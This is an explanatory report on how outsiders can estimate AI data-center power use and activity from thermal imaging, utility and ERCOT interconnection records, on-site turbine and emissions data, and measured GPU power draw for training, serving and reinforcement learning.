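SatVu's main offer for data centers, advertised in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), is a way for investors to find out when a new site starts operating. A SatVu executive told Payload that the images can show when air conditioning comes on, when a substation starts giving off heat, or when water cooling is in use. These are all changes from off to on, and detecting them would help trackers such as Epoch AI, which often has to guess an opening date from the age of a roof. SatVu's promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" is too strong, because clouds block the infrared radiation its cameras record.

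### The dispute over heat islands

If a data center warmed the land for kilometres around it, even a coarse public sensor could detect it starting up. *The data heat island effect*, a March 2026 preprint by Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, reported such warming. They estimated that the land surface warmed by an average of 2.07 °C after a data center opened, and by 0.3 to 9.1 °C at individual sites. An average rise of 1 °C extended 4.5 km from the sites, and some effect reached 10 km.

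They used temperatures from MODIS, a NASA satellite instrument, for 2004 to 2024 on a 500-metre grid. From a database of more than 11,000 data centers, they selected 8,472 outside densely built cities. They removed seasonal effects and compared each site with its own past:

temperature increase = average for the opening month − average for the previous k months

The main result used the previous five years (k = 60). With periods from one to ten years, the average stayed between 2.03 and 2.12 °C.

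This comparison cannot separate the servers' heat from the effects of constructing a large building. NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) explains that dense vegetation can keep forested rural land 10 to 20 °C cooler than urban surfaces. Clearing plants for roofs and roads could therefore warm a site before any servers are turned on. Uptime Institute points out that the preprint only implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat. The best evidence for waste heat is that the temperature rises abruptly in the month of opening, whereas construction would warm the ground more gradually.

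In November, a study in *Environmental Research Letters* reached the opposite conclusion. According to the publisher's summary, *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026), Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation and colleagues used 13 years of thermal satellite images to compare 12 data centers built near Tokyo between 2011 and 2025 with control sites. They analysed day and night separately, which matters because the sun dominates surface temperatures during the day, while waste heat should be easiest to detect at night.

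During the day, the ground became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler when a data center opened, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, the change directly above the buildings was negligible, and the warming across the whole cluster, several kilometres wide, was under 0.3 °C. In tests in dry and continental climates, the surface did warm at night, but this happened during construction, before the servers arrived.

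According to the study, warming as large as the preprint's would also take 6 to 43 times as much heat as the data centers could release. As a rough check, 100 MW spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 4.5 km comes to about 1.6 watts per square metre, while sunlight can deliver several hundred. Most of the preprint's 8,472 sites must also be much smaller than 100 MW, since Epoch AI estimates that just 99 large sites hold nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity.

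The Japanese study has the stronger evidence because it used control sites and checked whether there was enough heat to cause the effect. It did find that the air could be warmer, by less than 1 °C, within a few hundred metres of concentrated cooling vents in dry climates. But an observer relying on daytime ground temperatures around the Tokyo sites would have seen the ground get cooler as the sites opened.

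### The Memphis turbines

The best thermal evidence about an AI site comes from aircraft and shows gas turbines rather than cooling equipment. When xAI opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024, it brought in turbines to generate electricity until it had enough grid power. In January 2025 it applied for air-pollution permits for 15 turbines it planned to keep permanently, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*.

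The aerial photographs mentioned earlier showed 35 turbines, but local officials said that xAI was operating only 15, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), the campaign group that obtained the photographs. Ordinary images could not show how many were running. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a turbine's exhaust stack appears as a circle from above, but the circle looks much the same whether or not the turbine is running.

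In April, the law center sent up a photographer with a handheld thermal camera. According to DeSmog, the images showed heat from 33 of the 35 turbines. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, so some of the 33 might have shut down shortly before the flight. Still, the images were hard to reconcile with the officials' figure of 15. In July, the county permitted 15 turbines.

The journalist Evan Simon used a similar method in January 2026 at Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed 27 turbines to power its Colossus 2 data center. The turbines had no permits, and state regulators held that they didn't need them because they were on trailers. Simon flew a drone with a thermal camera from a garden across the street. In Gillies's *Inside the reporting*, he describes stacks that "looked like giant burning candles". He showed the images to three experts, including a former head of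 air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and concluded that at least 15 turbines were running.

Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, the article that came out of the flight, cites public records showing that xAI had used 18 of the 27 turbines since November. That number differs slightly from the drone count, but the two are compatible because the drone recorded one moment and the records covered months. The fleet kept growing, and by July, regulators' emails showed 59 unpermitted turbines for Colossus 2, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026).

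Running turbines are easy to detect because their exhaust is typically around 500 °C. A surface at that temperature radiates nearly 50 times as much as a surface at 20 °C, so a small error in temperature or emissivity cannot make one look cold.

Counting running turbines also gives a rough upper limit on the power they supply. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* puts the Southaven turbines at nearly 500 MW. If this figure covers the 27 turbines and they are about the same size, 15 of them could produce at most about 275 MW. They could have been producing much less, because turbines can run below full power.

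If the load at such a site fell by 10 percent, the operator might switch off one or two of the 15 turbines, and a drone could detect that. But the operator could also turn all 15 down slightly, and turbines stop for maintenance even when the load stays the same. Most large data centers also get at least part of their power from the grid, and a change in grid power would not show up at any nearby exhaust stack.

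### A 10 percent change in load

At a site without turbines, an observer using thermal images has to rely mainly on the cooling equipment. In the 100 MW example, the equipment was 15 °C warmer than the outside air. If the load fell to 90 MW and the fans kept moving the same amount of air, this difference would also fall by 10 percent, to 13.5 °C, so the surfaces would be 1.5 °C cooler.

That is close to the largest change to expect, because many cooling systems slow their fans when there is less heat to remove. If the airflow also fell by 10 percent, the air would leave at the same temperature, and the thermal image would not change.

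| Event | Approximate change in surface temperature |
|---|---|
| Load falls 10 percent, fans keep the same speed | −1.5 °C |
| Load falls 10 percent, airflow falls to match | 0 °C |
| GPU power falls 10 percent, so the site's load falls about 4 percent | −0.6 °C at most |
| The night is 3 °C warmer | +3 °C |
| The operator runs the cooling water 5 °C warmer | Up to +5 °C |

Wind adds to the uncertainty because it cools exposed metal but can also blow warm exhaust back into the chillers' air intakes, which makes the equipment hotter at the same load.

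The operator's settings can affect how hot a site looks more than the weather does. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) tests its simulations with cooling water supplied at 12 to 45 °C. In its case study of a data center in Tampa, Florida, a warm-water system had a PUE of 1.25, compared with 1.43 for air cooling. Warmer water usually means warmer equipment outdoors, so a site can look hotter in a thermal image while using less electricity for the same computing.

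Landsat would have little chance of detecting the change. If the cooling equipment filled a quarter of each pixel, a fall of 1.5 °C in its temperature would lower the pixel's temperature by only about 0.4 °C. The two satellites together pass about four times a month. Even without clouds, a random error of 1 °C per image would leave an error of about 0.7 °C in the difference between two monthly averages. Averaging would not remove the effects of the season or a new cooling setting.

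A sharper camera such as SatVu's would separate the cooling equipment from the roof. An analyst could also compare the equipment's temperature with that of an unheated building in the same image, which would cancel some of the errors from weather and the sensor. Even then, a steady temperature could mean either a steady load or a falling load with slower fans.

If the operator instead shut down one of ten identical halls, the site would again use 10 percent less power, but that hall's cooling equipment would drop from 15 °C above air temperature to about air temperature. A sharp thermal image could easily show this. But a company that moves chips from serving to research keeps them running, so any change in power would probably be small and spread across many halls.

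## What utility filings, permits and grid connection requests record

Before a data center can draw large amounts of power from the grid, its developer has to ask a utility for a connection. Once the site is running, the utility meters its use. These records give power in megawatts, so an outsider who can read them doesn't have to estimate it from cooling fans or heat in satellite images. Many documents about planned capacity are public, but very few show how much power a particular site uses.

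### From request to meter

A large site usually produces six kinds of document, roughly in the order below, though the air permit can come earlier or later.

| Document | Who files it | Main number | When | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request | Developer, through the utility | MW wanted in each future year | Often years before operation | Often only as regional totals |
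| Load study | Utility or grid operator | MW the grid can supply, and the cost of upgrades | Often years before operation | The resulting grid plans, but often not the study of one site |
| Supply contract | Utility and customer | MW reserved, and the minimum payment | Before the utility builds the connection | Rarely, though standard terms are public |
| Air permit | Site owner | Number and size of generators or turbines | Normally before installation | Usually |
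| Energisation request | Developer or utility | MW the site may draw | Shortly before operation | In Texas, only as a total |
| Meter readings | Utility | MWh used and highest MW | During operation | Almost never |

An interconnection request is an application to connect a new large electricity user or generator to the grid. In Texas, the developer applies to the local utility, which forwards the documents to ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas), the operator of most of the state's grid. ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page has the forms for sites of 75 MW or more. In the current round, called Batch Zero, developers had to send most of these forms to the utilities by 10 July 2026, and the utilities had to send theirs to ERCOT by 24 July.

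The load study then shows whether power lines and substations can carry the extra load. ERCOT used to study projects one at a time, but one project can use up spare line capacity that another needs, so Batch Zero covers many projects together. According to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to Texas legislators, the study will specify how many megawatts each project may draw in each year from 2028 to 2032, what the developer must pay, and which transmission lines need upgrades. ERCOT expects to publish the final transmission plan in autumn 2027.

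The supply contract sets out how much power the utility will reserve and what the customer will pay. Utilities treat most such contracts as confidential, and when a state regulator reviews one, the public version often has the customer's name and the quantities blacked out. A large-load tariff is a published set of terms for every customer above a certain size, usually including a minimum payment, a deposit and a fee for leaving early. It doesn't show which customers signed up or for how many megawatts.

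Air permits are the most informative public documents about a single site. Nearly every data center needs one for its diesel generators, and Epoch AI uses the permits to learn the number and size of a site's generators. If a permit lists 45 generators of 3 MW each, for example, the site will have 135 MW of backup power. Operators often size the backup for the data center's peak load, so the total gives a rough estimate of capacity. The estimate can be too high if some generators are spares, or much too low if the site backs up only part of its load, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest sites. Permit applications often also include blueprints, the number of buildings, the address and the owner's name.

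Many American local governments have searchable online permit databases, but some publish little, and the rules on publishing permits differ even more between countries. Permits describe plans, which may change after the owner files them. A site can also have equipment that its permits don't cover, like the extra turbines in Memphis.

In Texas, ERCOT must approve a large new site's request before the site first connects to live power, a step called energisation. The approval limits the site's load, and the owner must apply again to raise that limit. On 3 August 2026, after a directive from Governor Greg Abbott, ERCOT paused approvals for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more (ERCOT, 2026). An observer who saw no new approvals in the following weeks could easily have mistaken this political decision for a drop in demand.

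### The gap between requests and use in Texas

ERCOT's published figures show how much the early documents overstate the electricity that data centers and other large users actually draw.

| Stage, July 2026 | MW |
|---|---|
| Requested | About 498,000 |
| Requested, with studies that qualify for Batch Zero | About 205,000 |
| Approved to energise | 9,456 |
| Observed at peak | 4,370 |

The two larger figures come from Vegas and describe the queue on 28 July. The first is the sum of five categories covering 688 projects, so the average request was for more than 700 MW. The largest category consisted of 315 projects, totaling 274 GW, that had no qualifying study. The two smaller figures come from ERCOT (2026). For every 100 MW companies had requested, ERCOT had approved about 1.9 MW and observed about 0.9 MW in use.

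Data centers made up about 90 percent of the queue in June, according to ERCOT (2026). The rest includes other large users, and the observed load also includes bitcoin mines, so these totals do not measure AI demand alone.

The requests also total almost six times the Texas grid's record peak demand as of June 2026, which was 85,508 MW in August 2023. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* reports a preliminary ERCOT forecast that peak demand will reach 367,790 MW in 2032, more than four times that record, with more than 250,000 MW of it from large projects.

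Much of the gap between requests and use comes from timing. The queue includes projects planned for as late as 2033, and a genuine request for 2031 need not add any load in 2026. The queue is therefore almost useless for estimating current load, but the comparison does not show that 99 percent of the requests are speculative.

In autumn 2025, ERCOT had approved 7,502 MW and observed a monthly peak of 4,126 MW, according to ERCOT (2025). By July 2026, approvals had grown by 26 percent and the observed peak by only 6 percent. Requests had grown much faster than either. According to calculations in the unofficial tracker lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, the queue of requests rose from 38.1 GW in September 2022 to about 439 GW in May 2026.

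The observed figure overstates the gap between approval and use because it covers only one month. ERCOT adds together each site's highest load during the month, even if the peaks occurred at different times (ERCOT, 2026). A site that reached 100 MW in June but only 60 MW in July would count as 60 MW in the July total.

ERCOT also publishes a figure based on each site's highest load ever, which came to 5.9 GW in April 2026, with another 3.2 GW approved but not yet operational (ERCOT, 2026). By this measure, sites had at some point used about 65 percent of their approved load, compared with 46 percent by the monthly measure in July. Some of the difference probably comes from bitcoin mines, which often cut their load when electricity is expensive. The all-time figure also cannot show a decline, because a site's record load stays the same however little power it uses afterwards.

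### Duplicate and speculative requests

A company that wants one 500 MW data center but doesn't know where it can get power soonest may file requests at three locations, planning to build at whichever is approved first. The queue would then show 1,500 MW, although the company intends to use only 500. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* calls such duplicate requests "phantom" loads and attributes many of them to the largest cloud companies.

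Other requests come from developers who have land but no customer. A place in the queue makes a site worth more to potential tenants, so a developer can profit from a request without building anything itself. Developers can also request more power than they expect to need, to leave room for growth. According to ABC13, joining the Texas queue took little more than an information form, so a company risked far less by filing early than by filing too late.

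An outsider can rarely remove the duplicates from the total. According to lli-radar, ERCOT's public record of the queue consists of slides with total megawatts, not a list of projects. When ERCOT decided in September which projects to include conditionally in Batch Zero, it sent each utility the results for that utility's own projects, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). Even with a list of projects, an outsider might not be able to tell that two applications from differently named subsidiaries were for the same computers.

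Utilities and regulators have started to make grid connection requests more expensive. The clearest effect was in Ohio, where the state regulator approved a tariff for new data centers in July 2025. For up to 12 years, a new data center above 25 MW served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it signs up for, even if it uses less. AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centers then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

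Under such a tariff, if the company in the example signed up for 500 MW at each of three sites, it would have to pay for at least 1,275 MW while using only 500. In Ohio, more than half of the listed demand disappeared without any data center switching off computers. Some of the 17 GW that left the list may have been genuine projects that moved to cheaper places, so the drop does not measure exactly how much was speculative.

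Stricter entry requirements can have a similar effect. Utility Dive reports that the Texas utility Oncor had nearly 300 GW of large projects in its pipeline, of which about 44 GW qualified for Batch Zero under ERCOT's new financial and technical criteria. The other projects could still return in a later round, so their exclusion is weaker evidence than a developer's decision to withdraw.

ERCOT is now checking the projects that did qualify. Developers and utilities have to answer detailed questions, supply supporting documents and swear that their answers are true. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that the pause in approvals could also affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast. The audit should produce a more believable list of future sites, though its questions concern whether a project is eligible to connect.

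### Federal rules on large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the high-voltage grid, except in most of Texas. On 18 June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to defend or improve their rules for large electricity users, including those located beside power plants. All six answered on 17 August, according to Interconnection.fyi. Because the orders addressed each operator's rules separately, they did not create a single national queue or a public register of data centers.

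California's grid operator, CAISO, had circulated a proposal five days earlier. It would define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak load of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. Customers could choose between two kinds of flexible connection. CAISO planned to send a full version to FERC in November.

California's threshold is lower than the 75 MW used in Texas, so CAISO's process would cover some sites that ERCOT's would not. But both definitions depend on the size of the electrical connection. A data center that switched from serving customers' requests to running its own experiments would still be the same utility customer with the same peak load.

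Sites that generate all their own electricity may avoid these processes. ERCOT notes that a facility with no grid connection would generally fall outside its interconnection process, though it might still have to register with the state's utility commission. A queue can therefore omit some of the largest data centers, even when it overstates how many will connect to the grid.

### What the Memphis utility disclosed

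Utilities sometimes publish how much power they supply to a single data center, especially when residents worry about its effect on the grid. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's public utility, did this for xAI's first Colossus site.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the utility labelled two substations on a satellite image in July 2024, an existing one of 8 MW to the northeast of the building and a future one of 150 MW to the northwest. In May 2025, the utility reported that xAI was receiving 150 MW in total, 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. It also said xAI had asked for another 150 MW, which the utility expected to supply that autumn through a further substation, bringing the total to 300 MW.

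These numbers are much more precise than the estimate from the site's cooling equipment. An outsider who added the two labels from 2024 would get 158 MW, but the utility's later statement shows that the two substations together supplied 150 MW.

The May announcement also gave observers several months' notice that the site's grid supply was about to double, and they could check the claim by looking for the new substation in satellite images.

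The 150 MW is the grid power available to xAI, but the utility did not publish how much of it the computers used each hour. The figure also excludes power from the gas turbines on the site. If xAI had replaced 20 MW of grid power with power from its turbines, metered grid use would have fallen even though the computers were getting the same amount of power.

### Records of actual use

Several organisations collect data on the electricity or fuel that data centers use. Their records differ greatly in how frequent the readings are and how soon outsiders can see them.

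| Record | Time resolution | Publication delay | Figures for single sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's customer meter | Commonly 15 minutes to an hour | Not normally published | Yes, but confidential |
| ERCOT's total for large loads | Monthly peak | Two to three weeks | No |
| US survey of utility sales (Form EIA-861) | Yearly | Most of a year | No |
| EU data-center database | Yearly | At least four months | Not for the public |
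| US power-plant survey (Form EIA-923) | Monthly | About two months for plants that report every month | Yes, for power plants |
| US chimney monitors | Hourly | One to four months | Yes, for generators the rules cover |

The utility's meter readings are by far the best of these records. Meters at large sites are typically accurate to within about half a percent, and they record every interval because the utility bills from the readings. A large customer usually pays for both the total energy it used in the month and the highest power it drew. Those two numbers give the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. If a site used 54,000 MWh in a 30-day month and peaked at 90 MW, its average load was 75 MW (54,000 ÷ 720 hours) and its load factor was about 0.83.

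Utilities keep these readings confidential because a competitor could learn a lot from them. The public usually gets only totals that combine many customers. ERCOT publishes its monthly overview unusually quickly, and the June 2026 edition is dated 16 July, but the overview combines every approved large load in ERCOT's area into one number.

Form EIA-861, the US Energy Information Administration's yearly survey of utilities, records each utility's electricity sales to broad groups such as homes, businesses and industry. Most data centers are in the business group, along with shops, offices and hospitals. An outsider can sometimes spot a very large data center in a small rural utility's territory, because it may use more electricity than all the other businesses there combined. But a yearly total doesn't show when during the year the load changed.

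The EIA began pilot surveys of data centers in 2026, starting in a few regions. The pilots test whether the agency can find the right companies and whether those companies can answer its questions. They do not yet provide a regular series that an observer could check for month-to-month changes.

The European Union already requires annual reports from operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, they must submit data for the previous calendar year to a European database by 15 May. The reports include the site's total electricity use and the amount used by IT equipment, so regulators can calculate PUE instead of assuming it. The European Commission publishes totals for countries and for the EU as a whole, but the figures for individual sites stay confidential.

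A yearly report would be a poor way to detect a sudden change, even if it were public. If a site's load fell by 4 percent in mid-November and stayed there, the drop would affect only about six weeks of the year and lower the yearly total by less than half a percent. The operator would not have to report that total until the following May.

### Fuel and emissions at on-site power plants

A data center that burns gas to make its own electricity may have to report its fuel or its emissions. These reports can be more revealing than anything a grid-connected site publishes, because fuel use follows the electrical load:

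electricity generated = energy in the fuel × efficiency of the turbines

A gas plant with an efficiency of 35 percent burns fuel at a rate of about 286 MW to produce 100 MW of electricity. An outsider who knows the plant's monthly fuel use and turbine type can estimate its average load. The main uncertainty is efficiency, which falls when a turbine runs well below full power or the weather is hot. If the load drops by 10 percent and every turbine reduces its output, fuel use may therefore fall by less than 10 percent.

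The EIA collects monthly fuel and generation data through Form EIA-923. Grid-connected plants of at least 1 MW must file it, though many of the smaller ones report only once a year. Plants with no grid connection do not have to file, so the data leave out some of the sites where fuel figures would be most useful.

Under the US acid-rain and interstate air-pollution programmes, many power plants measure their chimney emissions continuously and report hourly data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Carbon dioxide is the most useful of these emissions for estimating load, because burning a given amount of natural gas produces nearly the same amount of it each time. Nitrogen oxide emissions depend much more on the flame temperature and the pollution controls.

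The programmes that produce hourly public records mainly cover generators above 25 MW that produce electricity for sale. The 27 turbines at Southaven averaged only about 18 MW each. Many small turbines can therefore supply a huge data center without creating the hourly record that a single large power station would.

Air permits can fill part of this gap. Owners of large pollution sources with US federal operating permits must submit monitoring reports at least every six months, and many permits also require them to record fuel use or operating hours. Outsiders can often request the reports from the state. But a monthly fuel total that arrives half a year later is more useful for checking compliance with the permit than for noticing a change in the computing. Backup generators are even less informative because they rarely run.

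### When only the use of the chips changes

A company that moves chips from serving users to research does not need a new connection, a larger substation or more generators, so its interconnection requests, load studies, contracts and air permits would stay the same. In Texas, it would have to apply to ERCOT only if it wanted to draw more than the approved load.

Some of these documents might change later if the research required more computing. A new request from the company would be evidence of expansion, but it would look just like a request from a company that expected more customers. It might also be one of three requests the company filed for the same building.

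Only the records of actual use could show the change itself. With the 4 percent fall in load from the earlier example, a 100 MW site would draw 96 MW, and its electricity use over 30 days would fall from 72,000 to 69,120 MWh. The drop is well above the utility meter's error, so someone with access to the bill would see it.

An observer who saw a 4 percent fall in power draw would still have to explain it, since cooler weather, repairs, a new cooling setting or a tenant leaving a few racks idle could also cause one. Hourly readings would help rule out the weather by letting the observer compare hours with the same temperature. More frequent readings might also reveal patterns that a monthly bill averages out.

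The public totals are far too broad to show a change like this at one site. ERCOT's sum of monthly peaks rose by 404 MW between June and July 2026, about 100 times the 4 MW change in the example. Even at a 1 GW site, a 4 percent change would be 40 MW, or about 0.06 percent of ERCOT's average load in June of about 65,700 MW (47,277 GWh over the month).

A peak figure can also hide a change completely. If the site ran at its old load for one hour of the month and 4 percent lower for the rest, its monthly energy use would fall by almost 4 percent, but ERCOT's figure for the site would stay the same.

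## How much power serving, training and idle chips draw

The examples so far assume that a new kind of work lowers the power draw of a site's GPUs by 10 percent. Measurements on real servers suggest that this is reasonable if the chips are busy both before and after the change. A busy GPU usually draws about 80 to 90 percent of its maximum power, whether it is training a language model or serving one. Power draw can change much more if the chips were serving few customers before, or if the new work leaves many of them waiting for other chips to finish.

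### Measurements on busy and idle chips

A chip's rated power is the most its manufacturer expects it to draw in sustained use. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. A server's rating covers its GPUs, its ordinary processors (CPUs) and sometimes its fans and other parts.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado has published one large set of measurements. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran training and inference tests for *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* on servers whose four H100s and two CPUs have a combined rating of 3,520 watts. They took up to ten readings a second, which can be downloaded as NLR's *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured GPU power for *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.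 Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a whole server with eight H100s and a rating of 10.2 kW for *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*.

*From Servers to Sites* (2026) gives a range for the prefill phase of inference, and *The xPU-athalon* (2026) gives one for the decoding phase, which produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

| State or work | Hardware | Model and amount of work | Typical power | Share of rating | Source |
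|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | One H100 | None | 72.5 W | 10% | Vercellino and colleagues, 2026 |
| Idle | Eight-H100 server | None | 1.86 kW | 18% | Latif and colleagues, 2024 |
| Pretraining | One H100 | Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters | 620–649 W | 89–93% | Morrison and colleagues, 2026 |
| Fine-tuning | Eight-H100 server | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters, batches of 128 | 7.92 kW | 78% | Latif and colleagues, 2024 |
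| Prefill | GPUs in general | Any new prompt | – | 80–90% | *From Servers to Sites*, 2026 |
| Decoding | A100 or H100 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | – | 50–60% | *The xPU-athalon*, 2026 |
| Serving | Four-H100 server | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters, 25 prompts a second | 2.8 kW | 80% | Vercellino and colleagues, 2026 |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model using a smaller collection.

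A server tends to draw a smaller share of its rated power than its GPUs do of theirs, because the server's rating assumes that every part runs at full power at the same time. In the test by Latif and colleagues, the GPUs were 93 percent utilised during the Llama training, but the server drew only 78 percent of its rating and never more than 8.42 kW. A stress test of the GPUs and CPUs together reached only 8.48 kW.

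The idle figures also depend on what the researchers counted. NLR's 72.5 watts is for the GPU alone. Counting only GPUs and CPUs, an idle NLR server drew about 420 watts, or 12 percent of its rating. Latif and colleagues measured at the rack's power supply, so their 18 percent includes fans and memory. *The xPU-athalon* puts idle GPUs at about 20 percent.

In earlier measurements from cloud data centers, published in 2024, Patel and colleagues found that training drew more power than inference, both on average and at peak. Vercellino and colleagues, citing the same work, report that peak power fell short of the maximum available by about 3 percent in training and 21 percent in inference.

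A poorly tuned training run can draw much less power than a well-run service, because power draw depends on how fully the job uses the chips. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same server. The server drew 46 percent of its rated power with 512 images in each batch and 61 percent with 4,096. The second run used a quarter as much energy as the first because it finished in about 5 hours instead of 26.

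### How batching changes the power of serving

Decoding draws less power than prefill because the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. To generate one token for one user, the chip reads the model's weights from memory but does little arithmetic with each one. Serving software therefore batches requests so that the chip can use the weights for many users each time it reads them.

*The 1/W Law* (2026) describes the effect on an H100 with a curve that other researchers fitted to measurements:

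power = floor + range ÷ (1 + e^(4.2 − log₂ b))

Here b is the number of requests the chip is handling, and the floor and the range are each about 300 watts. The formula gives about 304 watts for one request, 450 for 18 and 583 for 128. The floor is a fitted value, about four times the 72.5 watts an idle H100 draws.

The curve flattens at the top because the chip is approaching its limit. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 405 serving runs on Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 chips. More requests, longer prompts and larger models raised the power until the chip reached its limit. After that, extra work only made users wait longer. In NLR's tests of sustained serving, power levelled off near 2.8 kW at 25 prompts a second.

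Companies have a strong reason to run near the top of this curve. Wang and colleagues found that energy per output token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256. A service is therefore likely to use large batches whenever it has enough customers, which brings its power draw close to that of training.

Modern serving software also mixes the two phases of inference, because new prompts arrive while the GPU is still writing answers to earlier ones. *From Servers to Sites* found that a GPU's power draw closely follows the number of requests in progress. The same should be true of a company's own AI agents, which use the GPU while they write but not while they wait for a program to finish. If the company runs enough agents at once, some can use the GPU while others wait.

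### Reinforcement learning and experiments

Power draw varies more between chips during reinforcement learning, because many systems use one group of GPUs to generate rollouts and another to update the model. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues estimate that the chips generating rollouts drew about 600 watts each, or 86 percent of their rated power. The chips updating the model drew 130 to 220 watts, because they were idle about 75 percent of the time, waiting for rollouts.

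The average power per chip over the whole run depends on how many chips are in each group. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model used 68,500 GPU-hours for rollouts and 27,400 for updates, which works out to about 490 watts, or 70 percent of the rating. The 7-billion-parameter version split its GPU-hours equally and averaged about 410 watts, or 58 percent.

Chips that generate rollouts can also sit idle for long periods. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the first GPU to finish its share of a batch was then idle for about 76 percent of the rollout phase. A company that moved chips from a busy service to reinforcement learning might therefore use less electricity, at least until its engineers reduced the idle time.

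In the Olmo 3 project, each GPU drew nearly as much power during experiments as during the final training runs. Development, which includes trial runs, failed runs and comparisons of methods, used 82 percent of the GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues' totals imply an average of about 580 watts per GPU during development, 8 percent less than the roughly 630 watts during the final runs. This may be a useful guide to the power drawn by experiments in a research loop, although humans developed Olmo 3 and its models were small compared with those of leading companies.

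### Newer and different chips

Most of these measurements are for the H100. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) tested its successors, the B200 and B300, in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*. Both still came close to their limit on one large image model, drawing 95 to 97 percent of their rated power. But the B300 drew only 36 to 53 percent of its rated 1,100 watts on convolutional networks, an older type of image model that it ran slowly.

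There is less evidence about language models on these chips. In March 2026, *The 1/W Law* reported finding no published curve of power against requests for the B200. It instead scaled up the H100's curve and gave the result an uncertainty of 20 percent.

Power draw also depends on the type of model. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, while a dense model uses all of them. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) found that B200-generation chips stayed well below their power limit when decoding with a mixture-of-experts model but came close to it with a dense model of similar size. A company could therefore change its power use by replacing one model with another, without changing the balance between serving and research.

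An observer would learn even less from the power draw of some other manufacturers' chips. *The xPU-athalon* reports that Cerebras's system draws its full rated power in both prefill and decoding, and about 80 percent of that when idle. A site full of these systems would draw nearly the same power whatever the company did with them.

### From one server to a whole site

NLR's researchers used their readings to simulate a year of operation at two data centers, one rated at 10 MW for training and fine-tuning and one rated at 1 MW for serving. They varied the average occupancy, the share of servers doing any work. The table shows each site's average power as a share of its rating, excluding cooling.

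| Average occupancy | Training site | Serving site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 40% | 36% | 39% |
| 60% | 47% | 53% |
| 80% | 59% | 66% |
| Highest power reached | 73% | 80% |

At the same occupancy, serving drew 2 to 7 percentage points more than training. Patel and colleagues found the opposite, and the difference is probably due to the training jobs NLR chose. One of them gave each GPU a single example at a time and kept moving data to and from the CPUs' memory. Another had long testing phases, and its power draw on 16 servers swung between about 12 and 48 kW. The chips that pretrained Olmo 3 were much busier, so the simulation is weak evidence about large, carefully tuned training runs.

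Occupancy has a more reliable effect. Filling another 20 percent of the servers added 12 to 14 points at each site, more than the difference between training and serving.

A serving site also needs idle servers in reserve, because customers expect quick answers at the busiest hour. In the simulation, the serving site failed to process 3 percent of requests at 60 percent occupancy and 15 percent at 80 percent. Training jobs can wait, and at 80 percent occupancy three-quarters of the training site's jobs queued, for 6.5 hours on average. A company can therefore keep a larger share of chips busy at a research site than at a serving site, so the research site would draw more power on average even if each busy chip drew slightly less.

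Demand for serving also varies with the time of day. In the simulation, which used request data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, traffic rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. At 60 percent occupancy, the serving site drew 0.49 MW or less for half the year, but reached its maximum of 0.80 MW for at least a tenth of it. Customers in several time zones would flatten this pattern.

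However, a daily rhythm does not prove that a site is serving. The training site had one too, because the simulation used job records from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where researchers submitted more work after 8 a.m. and the most after 4 p.m. At 80 percent occupancy, the rhythm faded at both sites because most of the servers were already full.

Shorter variations mostly cancel out when many people use a service. One server's power jumps when a long prompt arrives, but thousands of servers receive their prompts at different moments. If each server's power varied randomly and independently by 20 percent, the total for 1,000 servers would vary by only about 0.6 percent (20 ÷ √1,000). When many chips train one model in step, their power rises and falls together, so second-by-second readings can show swings that averages hide.

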